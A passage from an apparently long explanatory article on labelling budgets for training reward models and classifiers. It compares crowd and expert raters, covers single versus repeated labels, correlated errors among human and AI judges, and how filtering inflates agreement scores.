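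Karger and colleagues' method resembles Dawid and Skene's. It scores each item by adding up its labels, weighted by trust in the raters, and then updates the trust in each rater according to how well the rater's labels match the scores on other items. The method improves on a plain vote only if the raters overlap enough. If each item gets ℓ labels and each rater labels r items, (ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² must exceed 1. With three labels per item and a q of 0.16, each rater has to label at least 21 items. In a test with 28 workers who compared colours on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform, Mechanical Turk, the method started to beat voting at about eight labels per item.

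Their guarantee is far too loose for planning a budget, since it calls for 738 labels per item in the example above. A more practical result is that choosing each new label based on the answers so far doesn't change how the cost grows with q and ε, for the worst mix of raters and if workers never return. A developer whose raters do return can find the good ones and give them more of the work. Higher pay alone may not improve accuracy, since Karger and colleagues cite an experiment in which it only made workers faster.

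### Judging raters from single labels

Training doesn't require a correct answer for every item. But if each item has only one label, Dawid and Skene's method has no labels to compare and would rate every rater as perfect.

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, solved this by comparing raters with the model they are helping to train. Their procedure has four steps:

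1. Train a model on the raw labels.
2. Treat the model's predictions on the training items as correct, and estimate each worker's error table from the worker's disagreements with them.
3. Use the tables to calculate the probability of each possible true label for every item, given who labelled it.
4. Retrain the model, weighting each possible label by its probability, and return to step 2 if necessary.

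Two rounds of training were enough in their experiments.

In the earlier crowd, half the raters are right 90% of the time and the other half guess. If the first model is right on 80% of items and its errors are unrelated to the raters' errors, a good rater agrees with it on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of items and a guesser on 50%. After 100 items per rater, chance moves these rates by only about 5 points, so the two groups are easy to tell apart. The guessers' labels then get almost no weight.

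The first model must not memorise its training labels. A large network trained for long enough can reproduce all of them, including the wrong ones, and its predictions would then match every worker's labels. Each worker must also label many items.

For two classes and equally good workers, Khetan and colleagues proved that one label per item is the best use of a large fixed budget if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. The non-experts in the running example are less accurate than that, and at 70% accuracy three labels per item would be better than one under the theorem. But the theorem compares upper limits on the error, and under these limits the number of single labels required grows with 1/(1 − 2η)⁴, instead of 1/(1 − 2η)² as in the square law. In the experiments, single labels gave better results even with much less accurate workers.

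Khetan and colleagues simulated 1,000 workers labeling ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The budget was fixed at 1.2 million labels, enough to label every photograph once or about 133,000 of them nine times. Their method had the lowest error of those compared, and it did best with one label per photograph. One label per item was still best on CIFAR-10, even though only a fifth of the simulated workers were reliable and the rest guessed. With a version of Dawid and Skene's method, however, accuracy improved as the number of labels per item rose from one to five. So the advice to label once partly depends on having a way to judge the raters.

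The results on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, matter more because the labels came from real crowd workers, whereas simulated workers make conveniently random mistakes. Khetan and colleagues had the original workers' labels, about nine per image, for which of 80 kinds of object were present. They measured performance with the F1 score, which penalizes both missed objects and false alarms. With all of the labels on 35,000 images, their method scored 0.451, compared with 0.447 for Dawid and Skene's method, 0.433 for a majority vote, and 0.512 for training on the final, corrected labels. When they limited the budget to 35,000 labels, labeling as many images as possible once each was again best.

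In principle, one label per item is enough even for a developer who wants to know how divided people are. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) proves that a flexible enough model, trained to judge answers using unlimited data with a single yes-or-no preference per item, can learn what share of people prefer each answer.

### 12,000 items once or 4,000 items three times

Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, compared the two approaches on language tasks with a budget of 12,000 labels. They took datasets in which several annotators had labelled each item, and drew either one label for each of 12,000 items or three for each of 4,000. They also tried a compromise in which they labelled 10,000 items once, trained a model, and added two more labels to each of the 1,000 items whose labels the model fit worst. The scores below are averages over two or three models of different sizes.

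| Task | 12,000 items, one label each | 4,000 items, three labels each | 10,000 items, 1,000 of them relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting offensive posts | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 |
| Answering questions about news | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 |

Labelling every item three times gave worse results than any other method tested, including one label per item, in all 11 combinations of model and task. The differences are small, and for sentiment and news questions they are no larger than the typical variation between training runs, but a result this consistent is unlikely to be a coincidence. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) finds a similar pattern in training search models, where one relevant passage for each of many queries gave better top results than several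 passages for each of a few.

### When to clean suspect labels

The case for relabelling is weaker, as its lead over 12,000 single labels is at most 0.7 points. Relabelling also helped only when it targeted likely mistakes. When Chen and colleagues picked the 1,000 items at random instead of by poor fit, using one of the models, scores fell on all four tasks, to below those for 12,000 single labels.

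The running example gives the same result. If training weights all labels equally, 12,000 single non-expert labels are worth 1,920 perfect ones, while labelling 10,000 items and relabelling a random 1,000 is worth 1,737. On the sentiment task, about 57% of the items that Chen and colleagues flagged were mislabelled. At that rate, relabelling 1,000 flagged items instead of random ones raises the value to 2,008, slightly more than labelling new items. The break-even rate is 48%, so if new items are free, a developer should relabel only when at least about half the suspect labels are wrong. If a new item costs $1, the money for relabelling would buy only 1,000 more items, and the resulting 11,000 single labels would be worth 1,760.

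By the same arithmetic, discarding the 1,000 suspect items and spending the money on 2,000 new free items would do better still, at about 2,220. Chen and colleagues didn't test this. It risks discarding unusual or difficult items, which a model also fits badly and which may be the most useful for training.

They did vary how much of the budget to hold back for relabelling. On the sentiment task, the best split was to label 8,000 items once and relabel 2,000 of them, which reserves a third of the budget instead of the default sixth. Correcting for noise during training, without buying second labels, was a strong alternative. One such method beat relabelling on offensive posts and sentence implication, but did worse on sentiment and on a task with 28 emotions to choose from.

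Choosing items to relabel by how much their raters disagree can direct labels to the wrong items. Sheng and colleagues give the example of an item with 600 votes for one answer and 400 for the other. If raters are right 60% of the time, the majority answer is practically certain to be correct, but this method would keep selecting the item for more labels. It would also pass over an item with three matching labels, even though three matching labels are wrong almost a quarter of the time. Sheng and colleagues got better results by combining the probability that the majority is wrong with the model's uncertainty. At 40% noise, this gave an average accuracy of 79.5% over their 12 datasets, compared with 73.7% when they spread the extra labels evenly.

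Some items are not worth another label even when their answers are uncertain. Chen, Lin and Zhou (2014), in *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling*, give the example of judging from a photograph whether someone is an adult. A few labels are enough for a person over 25, but careful raters will keep disagreeing about someone close to 18. When the budget is limited, Chen, Lin and Zhou advise setting aside the few most ambiguous items and spending the money on those that another label could settle.

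## What happens when cheap raters share the same mistakes?

Another label helps only if raters are more likely to be right than wrong about the item. When most of them hold the same false belief, extra labels make the wrong answer look more certain. Shared mistakes therefore limit how accurate cheap labels can be, no matter how many you buy, so above a certain budget expert labels are the better purchase, even at 25 times the price.

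### Error rates that vary by item

Non-experts who mislabel 30% of items overall might mislabel 5% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones. Theorists call this pattern Massart noise. Under this model, each item x has its own error rate η(x), which is at most some limit η_b < 1/2, and errors on different items are still independent.

Learning still works because the correct label remains the more common one for every item. If a candidate model gets item x wrong, it disagrees with a label on that item with probability 1 − η(x), while a perfect candidate disagrees with probability η(x). The gap is 1 − 2η(x), which is at least 1 − 2η_b. A candidate with a true error of ε therefore has an observed error at least ε(1 − 2η_b) above the perfect candidate's. The earlier bound on the number of labels used this same gap, so it still holds with η_b in place of η.

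But if no candidate is perfect, Massart noise can change the ranking, which random noise never does. Suppose reward model A is wrong on 10% of items, all of them easy ones with 5% label error. This raises its observed error by 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 points. Reward model B is wrong on 20% of items, all of them hard ones with 45% label error, which raises its observed error by only 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 points. The developer would choose B, which makes twice as many mistakes as A.

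Finding a good candidate can also take far more computing time than under random noise. Even for halfspaces, which are simple classifiers that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold, the first efficient method came in 2019, in Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos's *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*. The method guarantees an error of at most η_b + ε, measured against the noisy labels. Until then, nobody knew whether an efficient method could guarantee even 49% error when at most 1% of labels were wrong, according to *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020).

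### When most raters are wrong

Massart's condition fails once the error rate for some kind of item passes one half. Suppose 60% of non-experts wrongly believe that food makes ibuprofen safe with warfarin. Each label on such a question then has a 40% chance of being right, and voting makes things worse:

| Labels on the item | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 3 | 35% |
| 11 | 25% |
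| 101 | 2% |

Aksu (2026) proves in *Odds Law* that if n independent raters each have an accuracy p below one half, the chance of a correct majority is at most e^(−2n(½ − p)²), which shrinks exponentially as n grows. More labels also make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. A typical set of 101 labels splits 61 to 40 in favour of the wrong answer. A developer who assumes that raters are right 70% of the time, as they are on average, would calculate odds of (0.7/0.3)²¹, or about 50 million to one, that this answer is right.

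The average noise rate can hide shared mistakes. Non-experts who give the wrong label 60% of the time on a tenth of the items, and 27% of the time on the rest, have an overall noise rate of 30%. With enough labels per item, a majority vote would be wrong on that tenth and right on the rest, and buying more labels would not change that. In the worst case, a 30% noise rate could produce wrong majorities on almost 60% of items, because a majority is wrong once just over half of an item's labels are wrong. AI labels carry the same risk. Diochnos points out that a previously trained model may be wrong more than half the time on some of the material it labels.

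People's errors cluster on particular items. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, studied 500 sentence pairs for which four annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from the other. They split the variation in error rates among the item, the annotator and the occasion, and the item accounted for about 80%. Ambiguous items had nine times the odds of error, but that figure is partly circular because they used the annotations to decide which items were ambiguous. They also treated the consensus label as correct, so a mistake that all four annotators shared would not have counted as an error.

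### Deliberate errors

How much damage could a rater do on purpose? If an adversary can replace both the item and its label in a share of the training examples, no learning method can guarantee an error below ε once that share reaches

ε / (1 + ε).

For a target error of 10% the limit is 9.1%, and for a target of 1% it is 0.99%. Diochnos presents Kearns and Li's proof. Suppose one question in ten is about warfarin, and two candidates give opposite answers to those questions but agree on everything else. The adversary controls 9.1% of the examples and makes them all warfarin questions with the wrong label. Genuine warfarin questions make up a tenth of the remaining 90.9%, which is also 9.1% of all examples. The developer therefore sees equal numbers of labels for each answer, and no amount of additional data will show which candidate is right.

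This limit applies only if the adversary can change items as well as labels. If it can change only labels, and only on randomly chosen items, the developer can tolerate any rate of tampering below 50% with no more labels than random noise would require. Random noise would make the labels on all of those items wrong, while the adversary can leave some correct. Compared with random noise, each label left correct removes one disagreement from the perfect candidate's count and at most one from any other candidate's, so the perfect candidate's lead can't shrink.

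This result doesn't cover biased non-experts, even though they supply only labels, because the adversary in the theorem can't choose which items to mislabel. It can corrupt only a minority of the labels on any topic, such as warfarin, whereas non-experts with a false belief about warfarin concentrate their errors on the warfarin questions. In Diochnos's example, an attacker who does choose the items can force an error of ε by mislabeling slightly more than ε/2 of the data. Wrong labels on just over 5% of the data, whether from an attacker or a common misconception, could therefore make a model wrong on 10% of items.

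### What a correlated crowd is worth

Most shared errors are less extreme than a wrong majority, and a correlation coefficient, ρ, measures how strongly raters' errors go together. Let each rater's error have variance σ². An average of k raters involves k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ², and the averaging divides their sum by k²:

variance of the average = (kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²) / k² = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/k.

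More raters shrink only the second term. Setting the whole expression equal to σ²/n, the variance for n independent raters, gives n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), which can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.2, no crowd is worth more than five independent raters:

| Raters | Equivalent number of independent raters |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 |
| 15 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 4.8 |
| No limit | 5 |

In the earlier example, a majority vote of fifteen independent non-experts matched an expert's 95% accuracy for $15 instead of $25. How much correlated errors lower the majority's accuracy depends on which items the errors fall on. Suppose two crowds each have an average accuracy of 70% and a correlation of 0.2 between raters' errors. Raters in the first are right 99% of the time on a third of the items and 55.5% of the time on the rest. Raters in the second are right 77% of the time on nine tenths of the items and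 8.5% of the time on the remaining tenth. With fifteen raters per item, the first crowd's majority is right on 78% of items and the second's on 89%. With a very large number of raters, the first crowd's majority approaches 100% accuracy, but the second's never exceeds 90%. Aksu proves that, in general, as raters are added, the share of items the majority gets wrong approaches the share on which raters are right less than half the time.

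Most recent measurements of ρ concern AI judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open models, making the ten equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Stronger judges shared more of their errors. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right on 91–93% of preference comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. A panel of eleven judges built from both strong and weak models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models, at 91.5% against 93.3%. A developer choosing a panel should therefore test its accuracy directly.

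*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges from seven model families, which made them worth about two independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items about whether one sentence implies another, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

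Human raters seem to share fewer mistakes. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are equivalent to between 4 and 5.8 independent ones, a correlation of 0.08 to 0.16. These estimates are probably too favourable to people, because the reference answer for each item was the majority view of 100 human annotators, so any misconception that most of them shared was treated as correct.

Asking the same AI model repeatedly adds very little. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. They split each error into a model's overall bias μ, its typical deviation on that particular question, and a random remainder. If A is the variance of the question-specific part and B the variance of the remainder, the expected squared error of an average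 of N answers is

μ² + A + B/N.

The error shared by a model's answers to the same question, A, made up about 91% of the variance. Averaging thirty answers from one model cut the error by a median of 1.7%, whereas the reduction would have been at least 74% if the errors on each question had been unbiased. The thirty answers were worth about 1.1 independent ones, and thirty answers from different models would be worth 1.65.

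### The budget at which experts overtake

When a developer should switch to experts also depends on which errors stay fixed and which shrink as labels are added. Suppose the developer wants to know how often well-informed people would prefer a new chatbot to the old one. The developer scores each label +1 if the rater prefers the new chatbot and −1 if not, then averages the scores. If true preferences are about evenly split, an error-free label has a variance of 1. If non-experts mislabel 30% of comparisons at random, correcting the average for those errors raises the variance of each label to 6.25, by the square law.

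Now suppose that non-experts are also swayed by the new chatbot's confident tone, which shifts their corrected average by b = 0.1. If informed people were split 50–50, non-expert labels would indicate a 55–45 split, no matter how many the developer bought.

At a price of c per label, a budget of B buys B/c labels. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance of the average, so with C for cheap labels and E for expert ones,

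cheap-label error = b² + σ_C² c_C / B

expert error = σ_E² c_E / B.

The two are equal at

B* = (σ_E² c_E − σ_C² c_C) / b².

For simplicity, treat experts as perfect, with a variance of 1. At prices of $25 and $1, B* is (25 − 6.25)/0.01, or $1,875. That buys 1,875 cheap labels or 75 expert ones. The square root of the expected squared error gives the typical error for each purchase:

| Budget | Typical error, non-expert labels | Typical error, expert labels |
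|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.150 | 0.224 |
| $1,875 | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| $10,000 | 0.103 | 0.050 |
| $100,000 | 0.100 | 0.016 |

When non-experts share a bias, cheap labels are therefore the better choice for small budgets and expert labels for large ones. $500 buys so few expert labels that chance does more harm than the non-experts' bias. At $10,000, the expert labels are twice as accurate, although when the noise was purely random, the same sum was worth five times as much if spent on non-experts. Spending another $90,000 on non-experts would barely reduce their error.

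B* is very sensitive to b because it depends on the square of b. The crossing is at $7,500 for a bias of 0.05 and at $187,500 for a bias of 0.01. With a budget of $10,000, experts are the better choice if b is above 0.043, which is a shift of about two percentage points in the share of people who prefer the new chatbot. Few developers know their raters' bias precisely enough to tell whether it is above that threshold.

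Experts' random errors matter less. Mistakes on 5% of items raise their variance to 1.23 and the budget at which they overtake non-experts to about $2,460. But if experts share a bias of their own, its square must be subtracted from b² in the formula, and experts who are as biased as the non-experts never overtake them.

The calculation is for estimating an average, but training has the same two kinds of error. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning with imperfect rewards and finds that more samples reduce the variance of each training step but don't remove a systematic bias. It also makes a strong argument for cheap labels when errors are random. Suppose spending c on a label gives it a variance of F + A/c, where F is noise that spending more doesn't remove and A is a constant. A budget B buys B/c labels, so the variance of their average is (Fc + A)/B, which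 is lowest when c is as small as possible. This conclusion no longer follows if the labels share a bias that spending more on each label would reduce.

*From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) applies a similar bias–variance analysis to choosing between expert labels and AI labels in medical imaging. Its training objective weights each source by the number of labels it provides. With 100 expert labels and 10,000 AI labels, the expert labels get about 1% of the weight. That is too little to correct much of the AI model's bias, so a developer who buys both kinds should not simply pool them.

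### Why agreement can't reveal a shared mistake

If 60% of raters call an answer safe, the answer may be safe and the raters 60% accurate, or it may be dangerous and the raters 40% accurate. Adding a thousand more raters would give a more precise estimate of the split but wouldn't show which case is true.

In *Multi-Agent Screening*, Chang and Zhang (2026) prove a general version of this. They assume that raters perceive the truth only through something they share, such as similar training data. The raters' answers then depend only on that shared view. The same answers can occur whether the view is right or wrong, so no statistic calculated from them can distinguish a correct consensus from a mistaken one.

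Methods that grade raters by how often they agree also miss shared mistakes, and they overrate correlated raters. Two raters with 70% accuracy and a correlation of 0.2 are both right on 53.2% of items and both wrong on 13.2%, so they agree on 66.4%. A developer who assumed their errors were independent would conclude that each rater was 79% accurate. For Kohli's nine judges, one such method, Dawid and Skene's, was right on 70.7% of items, slightly worse than a plain majority vote.

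Unanimous labels can still be wrong. Kohli's judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families gave the same wrong answer to 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions. Closer inspection confirmed that four of the six were real shared mistakes, each of which came from a common convention or rule of thumb. The four models were never unanimously wrong on 530 mathematics problems.

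Discussion between raters can make their agreement even less informative. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, the differences between AI models on the same team had shrunk by 93% after three rounds of debate, but the question-specific part of their errors was unchanged.

### What a small expert sample can find

An expert can catch a mistake that the raters share because the expert's knowledge comes from a different source than the mistake. If the majority is wrong on 10% of items, a random sample of 29 items labeled by an expert has a 95% chance of including at least one of the wrong ones. The sample costs $725, and the chance is the same whether each item had three non-expert labels or three hundred.

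The sample has to include items the raters agreed on. Developers often send only disputed items to an expert, which saves money but misses the mistakes that all the raters made. Experts also err on 5% of items, so they would disagree with the majority on about 14% of a random sample, and a second expert may have to check who was right.

It takes more labels to measure how common shared mistakes are than to find one. Chang and Zhang give the example of a conference with 1,000 submitted papers, where AI reviewers pass 200 to human experts. The experts have to read 192 of the other 800 to estimate, to within 50 papers and with 95% confidence, how many acceptable papers the AI reviewers missed. Adding more AI reviewers doesn't change the required precision or make the sample larger.

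A small sample of trusted labels corrects overall bias better than it corrects mistakes on particular items. When Fortuna and Bertalanič used questions with known answers to recalibrate their models, the overall bias disappeared, but the question-specific errors remained. Hossain and colleagues used 100 trusted labels per dataset to choose between majority voting and methods designed for correlated judges. On eight datasets outside their main experiments, the procedure chose majority voting every time, so knowing more about the errors didn't lead to a better way of combining the votes.

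Random samples are also a poor way to find rare mistakes. If one question in a thousand is about warfarin, the developer needs about 3,000 expert labels, costing $75,000, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Searching the items for dangerous topics and sending the matches to an expert costs much less, but the developer has to know which topics are dangerous.

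## How do experts and non-experts compare on the same items?

The running example assumes that experts mislabel 5% of items and non-experts 30%. When researchers had both groups label the same material, the gap varied a lot by task. It took about four non-experts to match one expert at rating the emotions in news headlines. But when 70 crowd workers scored ten English translations of the same Chinese texts, they ranked one of the two human translations seventh, behind five machine systems, while professional translators ranked it second.

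### Five tasks that most people can do

For *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) chose five language tasks with existing reference labels, mostly from experts, and bought ten new labels per item on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The 21,690 new labels cost $25.82, about a tenth of a cent each.

| Task | Items | Ten non-experts combined | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
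| Rating emotions in headlines | 100 headlines, 7 ratings each | 0.69 correlation with experts | 0.60 for one expert |
| Rating the similarity of two words | 30 pairs | 0.952 correlation with earlier ratings | 0.958 in an earlier study |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 800 pairs | 89.7% correct | Experts agree on 91–96% |
| Which of two events came first | 462 pairs | 94% correct | None |
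| Which meaning "president" has | 177 sentences | 99.4% correct | 98% for the best program |

The headline task shows most clearly how many non-experts it takes to match an expert, because six experts had rated the same headlines. One non-expert's ratings had an average correlation of 0.43 with the experts', and the average of four non-experts' ratings reached 0.61, just above a single expert. Two non-experts were enough to match an expert for anger, disgust and sadness, while surprise took nine. For fear, ten fell slightly short, at 0.69 against 0.71. The earlier formula for correlated raters closely fits the reported results for joy and surprise, and it suggests that about 15 non-experts would have matched the expert for fear. If an expert label costs 25 times as much as a non-expert label, 15 non-experts are still cheaper than one expert.

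Snow and colleagues also trained a simple word-counting model on the 100 headlines. With one label per headline, non-expert labels produced a better model than a single expert's labels for five of the seven ratings. This is probably because each set of non-expert labels came from several workers, whose personal leanings partly cancelled out, whereas a single expert's leanings affect every label. The result is weak evidence about training because both kinds of model predicted the experts' ratings poorly, with average correlations of 0.14 and 0.12.

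The expert labels also contained mistakes. For one sentence about "the Egyptian president", the answer key marked the president as the head of a company, and nine out of ten non-expert workers disagreed. This was the only item in the task on which the non-experts' vote differed from the key.

These results are close to a best case for non-experts, since Snow and colleagues picked tasks they expected untrained people to find natural, such as judging whether a headline is sad.

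### Professionals and crowds judging translations

Judging a good translation takes more skill. WMT, an annual competition for translation systems, publishes human scores for its entries. For *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators rejudge a selection of the 2020 entries, along with some human translations. The set covered 1,418 segments translated from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English, with ten translations of each.

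The professionals marked every error they found, up to five per segment, and gave each one a category and a severity. A major error counted 5 points and a minor one 1 point, or 0.1 if it was only punctuation. A segment too garbled to analyse got 25 points. Three professionals from a pool of six judged each segment.

Unlike ordinary crowd workers, the raters in this task are experts and have to justify their scores. To separate the effects of these two differences, Freitag and colleagues had a second group of six professionals give each segment a simple score from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect), and had crowd workers use the same scale. The table shows the percentage of translation pairs that each group ranked in the same order as the professionals who marked errors, calculated from the published rankings. Guessing would give 50%.

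| Raters | Method | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's own raters | Score from 0 to 100 | 64% | 50% |
| Crowd workers | Score from 0 to 6 | 91% | 60% |
| Professionals | Score from 0 to 6 | 98% | 98% |

Expertise explains most of the difference in rankings, because professionals using the simple scale ranked the translations almost exactly as the professionals who marked errors did. The comparison isn't perfect, since the professionals gave three scores per segment and crowd workers gave one, but averaging across well over a thousand segments removes most of the random error in both cases.

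Error marking, the more detailed task, matters for individual segments. At that level, the professionals' simple scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.5 with their error marks, so the two methods put roughly a quarter of pairs in opposite orders. Simple expert scores are enough for a developer who wants to rank ten systems, but reward models learn from individual items and would benefit more from error marking.

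WMT's poor result for German is weak evidence about crowd workers, because the raters were researchers and translators. They scored different documents for different systems, and fewer than half the segments had a score after quality control. For Chinese, WMT used crowd workers, who compared each translation with a human reference translation instead of the original.

Crowd workers scored translations too generously, especially bad ones. For German, they scored the best translation 0.15 points higher than the professionals did and the worst one 1.53 points higher. As a result, the crowd's averages all fell between 4.85 and 5.31, while the professionals' ran from 3.32 to 5.16. Linguists produced one of the human translations by rewording an existing translation as freely as they could. Professionals ranked it above every machine system, but the crowd ranked it fifth and WMT's raters ranked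 it last. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check.

Almost all the automatic metrics entered in the competition matched the professionals' ranking of the machine systems more closely than WMT's human scores did. The metrics' average rank correlation with the professionals was 0.64 for German and 0.44 for Chinese. When Freitag and colleagues added human translations to the ranking, these figures fell to 0.12 and 0.16, because the professionals rated the human translations well above the machines' and the metrics mostly didn't. Cheap automatic labels can therefore be more accurate than cheap human labels and still fail to identify the best answers.

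The professionals also differed in severity. For Chinese, the harshest gave 79% more error points than the most lenient. A reliable ranking required about 951 expert ratings per system for German and 3,720 for Chinese. With a fixed number of ratings, rating three sentences from each of many documents worked better than rating longer stretches from a few.

### Accepting flawed translations

In a 2017 study by Castilho and colleagues, crowd workers gave machine translations higher scores than professionals did in all 11 languages tested, according to *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). When asked to correct the translations, the crowd workers changed very little. Castilho and colleagues' explanation was that untrained people miss subtle flaws and tend to accept a translation as it is when it is hard to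 fix.

This leniency can change a study's conclusion. In 2018, Microsoft researchers reported that their system had matched human translators at translating Chinese news, based on the judgments of bilingual crowd workers. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, had two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers rank translations of 299 of the sentences. The professionals ranked the human translations clearly above Microsoft's. In the non-experts' rankings, the gap was about a third as large and not statistically significant.

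Toral and colleagues also measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. It was higher between the two professionals (0.25) than among the non-experts (0.13), but 0.25 is still low, and two professionals are a small sample.

### Two experts and two crowd workers per chatbot answer

MultiPref is one of the few public preference datasets that allow the same comparison for chatbot answers. Two experts and two crowd workers judged each of its 10,461 pairs of answers. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) describes the experts as screened specialists and the others as ordinary crowd workers.

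Jha compared expert and crowd verdicts on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers agreed with each other. Of all these pairs, the groups gave different verdicts on 23.6%, including cases where one group saw a tie, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

A 9.2% reversal rate does not by itself show that experts and non-experts want different things, because chance could produce it. In the running example, two non-experts who agree are both wrong 0.09/0.58 = 16% of the time, while two experts who agree are almost never wrong. When both pairs of raters agree internally, the two groups would therefore name opposite winners about 16% of the time, even if all errors were independent. The comparison is rough because MultiPref's raters could also choose a tie.

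More strikingly, the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of pairs across the whole dataset, whereas experts with a 5% error rate and only two options would differ on 9.5%. The tie option explains some of the gap. Even so, 5% is clearly too low an error rate for experts comparing ordinary chatbot answers, though it may be wrong to call their disagreements errors.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined disputed comparisons from MultiPref and from HelpSteer2, an earlier Nvidia dataset, and classified the causes of disagreement. A single dispute could have several causes.

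| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answers | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in a poem | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Expert knowledge mainly helps with the last row. A physician, for example, has no special authority on whether an answer should use bullet points, so a developer who pays experts to compare everyday answers is mostly paying for their personal preferences. It would make more sense to tell all raters what length and format to prefer, and to send experts only the answers that may contain errors.

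Despite this disagreement, Jha found that expert and crowd labels ranked the six models in MultiPref identically. Differences on individual items mostly cancelled out in the averages, and the models were fairly far apart. With ten models spread over the same range, Jha estimates an 86% chance that at least one would rank differently under the two sets of labels.

Jha also tested three open-weight AI judges, and all three agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. A developer who checks an AI judge only against crowd labels will therefore overestimate how well it replaces an expert.

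### What specialist labels add to a reward model

Wang and colleagues gave specialists and generalists different items, so HelpSteer3-Preference can't show how the two groups would judge the same answer. But they trained separate reward models on parts of their 40,476 comparisons and tested these models on RM-Bench, where a model has to score a correct answer above one with a deliberate error, and on JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

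| Training data | Comparisons | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Science and mathematics (STEM) | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Code | 8,857 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| General, STEM and code | 32,413 | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Everything | 40,476 | 78.5% | 68.9% |

The STEM labels, which came from people with relevant degrees, did about as well as nearly four times as many general labels. If the raters were the only difference, that would be a replacement ratio of roughly 4. But the questions differed too, and science questions may be better training data for these benchmarks. The multilingual labels, whose raters only needed to be fluent in the language, produced the best RM-Bench score.

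The raters who labeled the code data had worked in software engineering, yet the model trained on their labels alone got 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, compared with 66.7% for the model trained on STEM labels. Wang and colleagues had told the raters to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, but JudgeBench tests only correctness, so the model may have scored lower because the raters followed their instructions.

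### Why an agreement of 0.89 is misleading

For the same dataset, Wang and colleagues report a κ of 0.89, using a version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. This is far higher than the 0.27 that Zhang and colleagues calculated for MultiPref with a similar measure. Most of the difference probably comes from filtering. Wang and colleagues kept only the three closest labels on each item and dropped the item if even those were more than two points apart.

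Suppose five raters give −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first answer and positive numbers favour the second. The three closest ratings are 1, 2 and 3, so the item stays in the dataset as a clear preference for the second answer, although two of the five raters preferred the first.

This filter cannot remove an item that has five valid preference labels. The scale has no zero, so at least three of the five labels must be on the same side, and labels on the same side are at most two points apart. Even if five raters picked options at random, their three closest labels would have a κ above 0.8.

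A κ of 0.89 after filtering is hardly evidence that the raters agreed, although they can't have been guessing, since the reward models learned from their labels. Filtering can raise κ a lot. For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues found a κ of 0.39 for preferences derived from the helpfulness scores with all labels included, while the dataset's filtered preference labels have a κ of 0.88. The two figures come from slightly different rating tasks, so filtering may not explain the whole gap.

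Filtering out outliers also hides any difference between specialists and generalists. After filtering, κ was 0.896 for general items, 0.894 for STEM and 0.897 for code. To judge a rater pool's reliability, a developer should ask for agreement on all the labels before filtering.

### How often physicians agree

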